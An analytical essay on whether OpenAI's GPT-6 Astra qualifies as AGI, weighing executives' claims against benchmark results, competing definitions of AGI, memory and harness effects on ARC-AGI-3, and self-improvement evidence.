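OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the day of the release by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI, and that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the one big moment he had expected. In Stratechery's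 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he had said only that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

His most quoted sentence is "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society links it to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript doesn't contain it. Horne (2026) already quoted "we're there" on release day in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, and added that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI.

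When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report relayed by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Some reports went further than his published remarks, which support only a personal opinion. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) said he told reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed to OpenAI itself the view that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

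Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to the Free Press Journal, he cited four years of progress in OpenAI's models and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra, and said another 400,000 Nvidia GPUs were on the way. None of this measures what Astra can do. Huang had also said in March that AGI had been achieved, but Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman had given him a definition that time, an AI that could build a technology business worth $1 billion. Between the two statements, he called the milestone senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot.

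Neither man named a definition or a threshold in September, so other people have to supply one. The table shows how Astra fares under each definition.

| Definition | Best evidence for Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Large gains in operating ordinary software | Acceptable work on most whole projects; any physical work |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Fewer actions than people on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | A measure of prior knowledge; open-ended tasks |
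| List of human abilities | Nearly perfect scores in advanced mathematics | A score for the full list; storage without tools |
| Continual learning | Good use of written notes | A comparison with an inexperienced copy after months of work |
| Self-improvement | Help with research under human direction | A better successor built without that direction |

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's strongest economic evidence concerns computer use. Programmers previously had to write a connector for each program before a model could operate it, which ruled out many jobs that depend on unusual software. Astra can work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as an employee does. Franzen reports that it scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On another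 test, AutomationBench, the score rose from 13.3% to 41.4%.

OpenAI did not publish a GPT-6 Astra result for GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes the omission, and the newsletter Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in either the announcement or the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes a model's tests and risks. No other OpenAI test comes closer to the Charter's wording, so the omission is odd for a launch that ended with talk of AGI, but it doesn't show that the score was bad.

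Independent results are mixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes tests by Artificial Analysis in which Astra gained around 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks and lost roughly as many on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. On the usual Elo scale, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of comparisons, so both changes are modest. Astra scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, failing about four of every five freelance projects. Even allowing for that test's bias towards multimedia, this is far from the Charter's standard of outperforming people at "most" work.

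Ben Goertzel told Musser, partly as a criticism, that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. Under the Charter, that speed could count in Astra's favour, because doing the same work faster is one way to outperform a person. But the Charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous". The OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese told reporters that she expected people to keep directing the work, at a higher level than before. The available evidence doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's definition, and the results on whole projects suggest that it doesn't.

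### Two scores on the same games

Astra's case looks much better under Chollet's definition, at least on the video games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations.

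| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects Astra's performance. On the standard harness it matters a great deal, although Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. A likely explanation for the difference is that the standard harness makes the model work out again what it had already understood, so some of the extra reasoning goes into repetition. Consistent with this, on the games Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

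OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the 99.9% score as saturating the test. Many reports compare that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW points out that the like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in two months.

Astra was also efficient in the sense Chollet cares about. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but concedes that on this measure it no longer does.

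The notes from the games show part of Astra's method. It invented a shorthand in which, for example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded where its character stood, that it carried nothing and which way it was facing. In a further trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game, it wrote separate programs to navigate, fight guards, predict patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. Its weights stayed the same throughout, so it acquired this skill entirely outside them.

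Astra cost much more per game than the human testers did. The adapter run cost $18,817 for at most 110 private games, or at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 for each one completed. A definition that included cost would therefore rank Astra below the people who played the same games.

### Why a perfect score would not be proof

When ARC Prize released the test, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI, and it kept to this after Astra. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but the games cover only a narrow range of skills. They also have a fixed goal and always respond to the same action in the same way, which is true of few things outside a game.

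Astra's prior knowledge is also as hard to control for as that of earlier models. Astra came out more than five months after the test, so its developers could have trained it on many games of the same general type without copying any of the private ones.

ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists later models at 100% (GPT-6.2), 99.09% (Google's Gemini 4 Carbon) and 97.72% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2). It doesn't show which harness produced each score. If a top score were proof of AGI, three companies would have built it by November. ARC Prize is now looking into tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

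### What the gap says about memory

The standard harness already gives a model external memory in the form of its notes, so the 37-point gap between the two best scores is the gain from preserving the model's reasoning as well. Astra's notes were unusually precise, but they evidently left out much of what it had understood about a game. This supports people who doubt that written notes can replace a memory. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the weights have to change, because the preserved reasoning was also stored outside the weights.

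Other harnesses have had equally large effects. Nvidia reported in August that Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without a harness, had cleared all 183 levels of the public games using one of Nvidia's. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reported 99.95% with the same model. Both vendors were testing their own products, and anyone can study the public games in advance. If the results carried over to private games, Claude Opus 5, released six weeks before Astra, would already have had most of the ability needed and mainly lacked a good way to keep track of the game.

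ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games on the standard harness. That seems too strict a condition for general intelligence, because the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next, and most people would do worse if they had to rely on notes after each move. TNW objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the adapter consists of documented features that any developer can use, unlike a harness fitted to particular games. The 62.7% is right for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the 99.9% is better for comparing it with a person.

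Neither figure says anything about memory beyond the end of a game.

### The list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* scores systems on ten abilities. Astra's total doesn't seem to be public, so any estimate has to rely on other tests. Its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, suggests a full or nearly full score for mathematics. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 should put it above GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. Retrieval from long-term memory has probably improved too, since the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, although a system that invents answers that often is still far from reliable. Less evidence is available on hearing and working memory.

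If Astra's weights stay fixed in use, as those of other released models do, it would score zero on storage with external tools switched off. That would limit its overall score to at most 90%, or about 38% under Fourati's measure. Astra therefore isn't AGI by this definition, mostly because the definition bans external tools, which Google DeepMind's framework allows.

### Continual learning

Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI had some connection to learning, that agents had become far more useful once they could write things down, and that a model that learned continuously might be AGI. Brockman replied that it matters whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, but that whether its memory is stored in the weights or in a scratchpad is one of the "details". He added that two years earlier researchers would have said they needed very long contexts, and that scratchpads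 with shorter contexts had gone "unreasonably far".

He is right that the mechanism is a detail, but applying his standard then requires evidence about results, and he offered only an impression. There seems to be no public comparison between a copy of Astra that has worked at a firm for months and a fresh copy.

Another of Brockman's remarks shows why such a comparison would be useful. He said that over the year OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that taught its models how the company does things. Many of these made Astra perform worse, because it found better approaches than the ones written down. This suggests that Astra generalises well, but also that a store of written experience can hurt performance as soon as the model using it changes. In this case people had to notice the problem, whereas a system that learned continually would have to discard its outdated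 advice itself.

### Self-improvement

According to Franzen, Astra was the first OpenAI model whose predecessors played a major role in supervising its training. This is evidence about the predecessors and the engineers who set up the process, so it doesn't show that Astra itself meets the self-improvement criterion. OpenAI also reported that people were still directing its research that month.

An example Brockman gave Stratechery comes somewhat closer. While designing its Jalapeño chip, OpenAI had a month left before a deadline and a model that kept finding optimisations. The engineers could verify that the changes were correct, so they let the model continue without stopping to understand them. When they read the changes afterwards, they found many improvements that were on their own list but that they would never have had time to make. For weeks, with little supervision, the model was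 improving hardware that later models will run on. People had still chosen the goal and built the checks that made it safe to supervise the model so little.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November, is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The original Astra had therefore not reached that level when Brockman welcomed the AGI era. A "High" rating also means only that a model can speed up developers' work, which is much less than replacing them.

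### Older tests, and Marcus's ten tasks

AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, a week after the launch. Unlike ARC Prize, it assessed Astra against many tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and the coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that Astra's results bear on several proposed components of general intelligence, that nobody had directly tested Astra on others, and that no generally accepted test exists.

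The comparison also raises the question of which system to credit. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with an ability that several systems showed together. That warning is sound for a claim about Astra, but the Charter's definition refers to "systems", so the two models could perhaps be judged together under it.

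The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Seven of them are demanding but ordinary:

- follow a new film
- follow a new novel
- write accurate short biographies
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without invented cases
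- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

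Astra has some claim to two of these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of new video games, though very simple ones, and the Navier–Stokes work involved turning a proof into checkable form, though the task covers any proof and this was only one. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about the other tasks. The list's great strength is that Marcus and Brundage fixed it long before Astra existed. But its pass mark is odd, because a system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still need to produce one of the three masterpieces, which almost no human could do. Missing the mark would therefore be stronger evidence against Astra having superhuman breadth than against it being as general as a person. The list also omits physical work and learning over months.

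### Who accepts the claim

Some people can accept that AGI is here without being impressed by Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas would say that AGI arrived several years before Brockman said it had. Goertzel, who thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, and Joscha Bach say that AGI has not arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists also disputed the claim.

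In November, Ethan Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. His verdict is more useful than a bare yes or no because he stated his standard, human experts at computer work, and tested the model against it. For example, he asked it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He reports in One Useful Thing that the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. This is impressive work, but it doesn't yet show that the business would earn $20,000. Mollick himself says his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, so a machine could meet it and still fall well short of OpenAI's.
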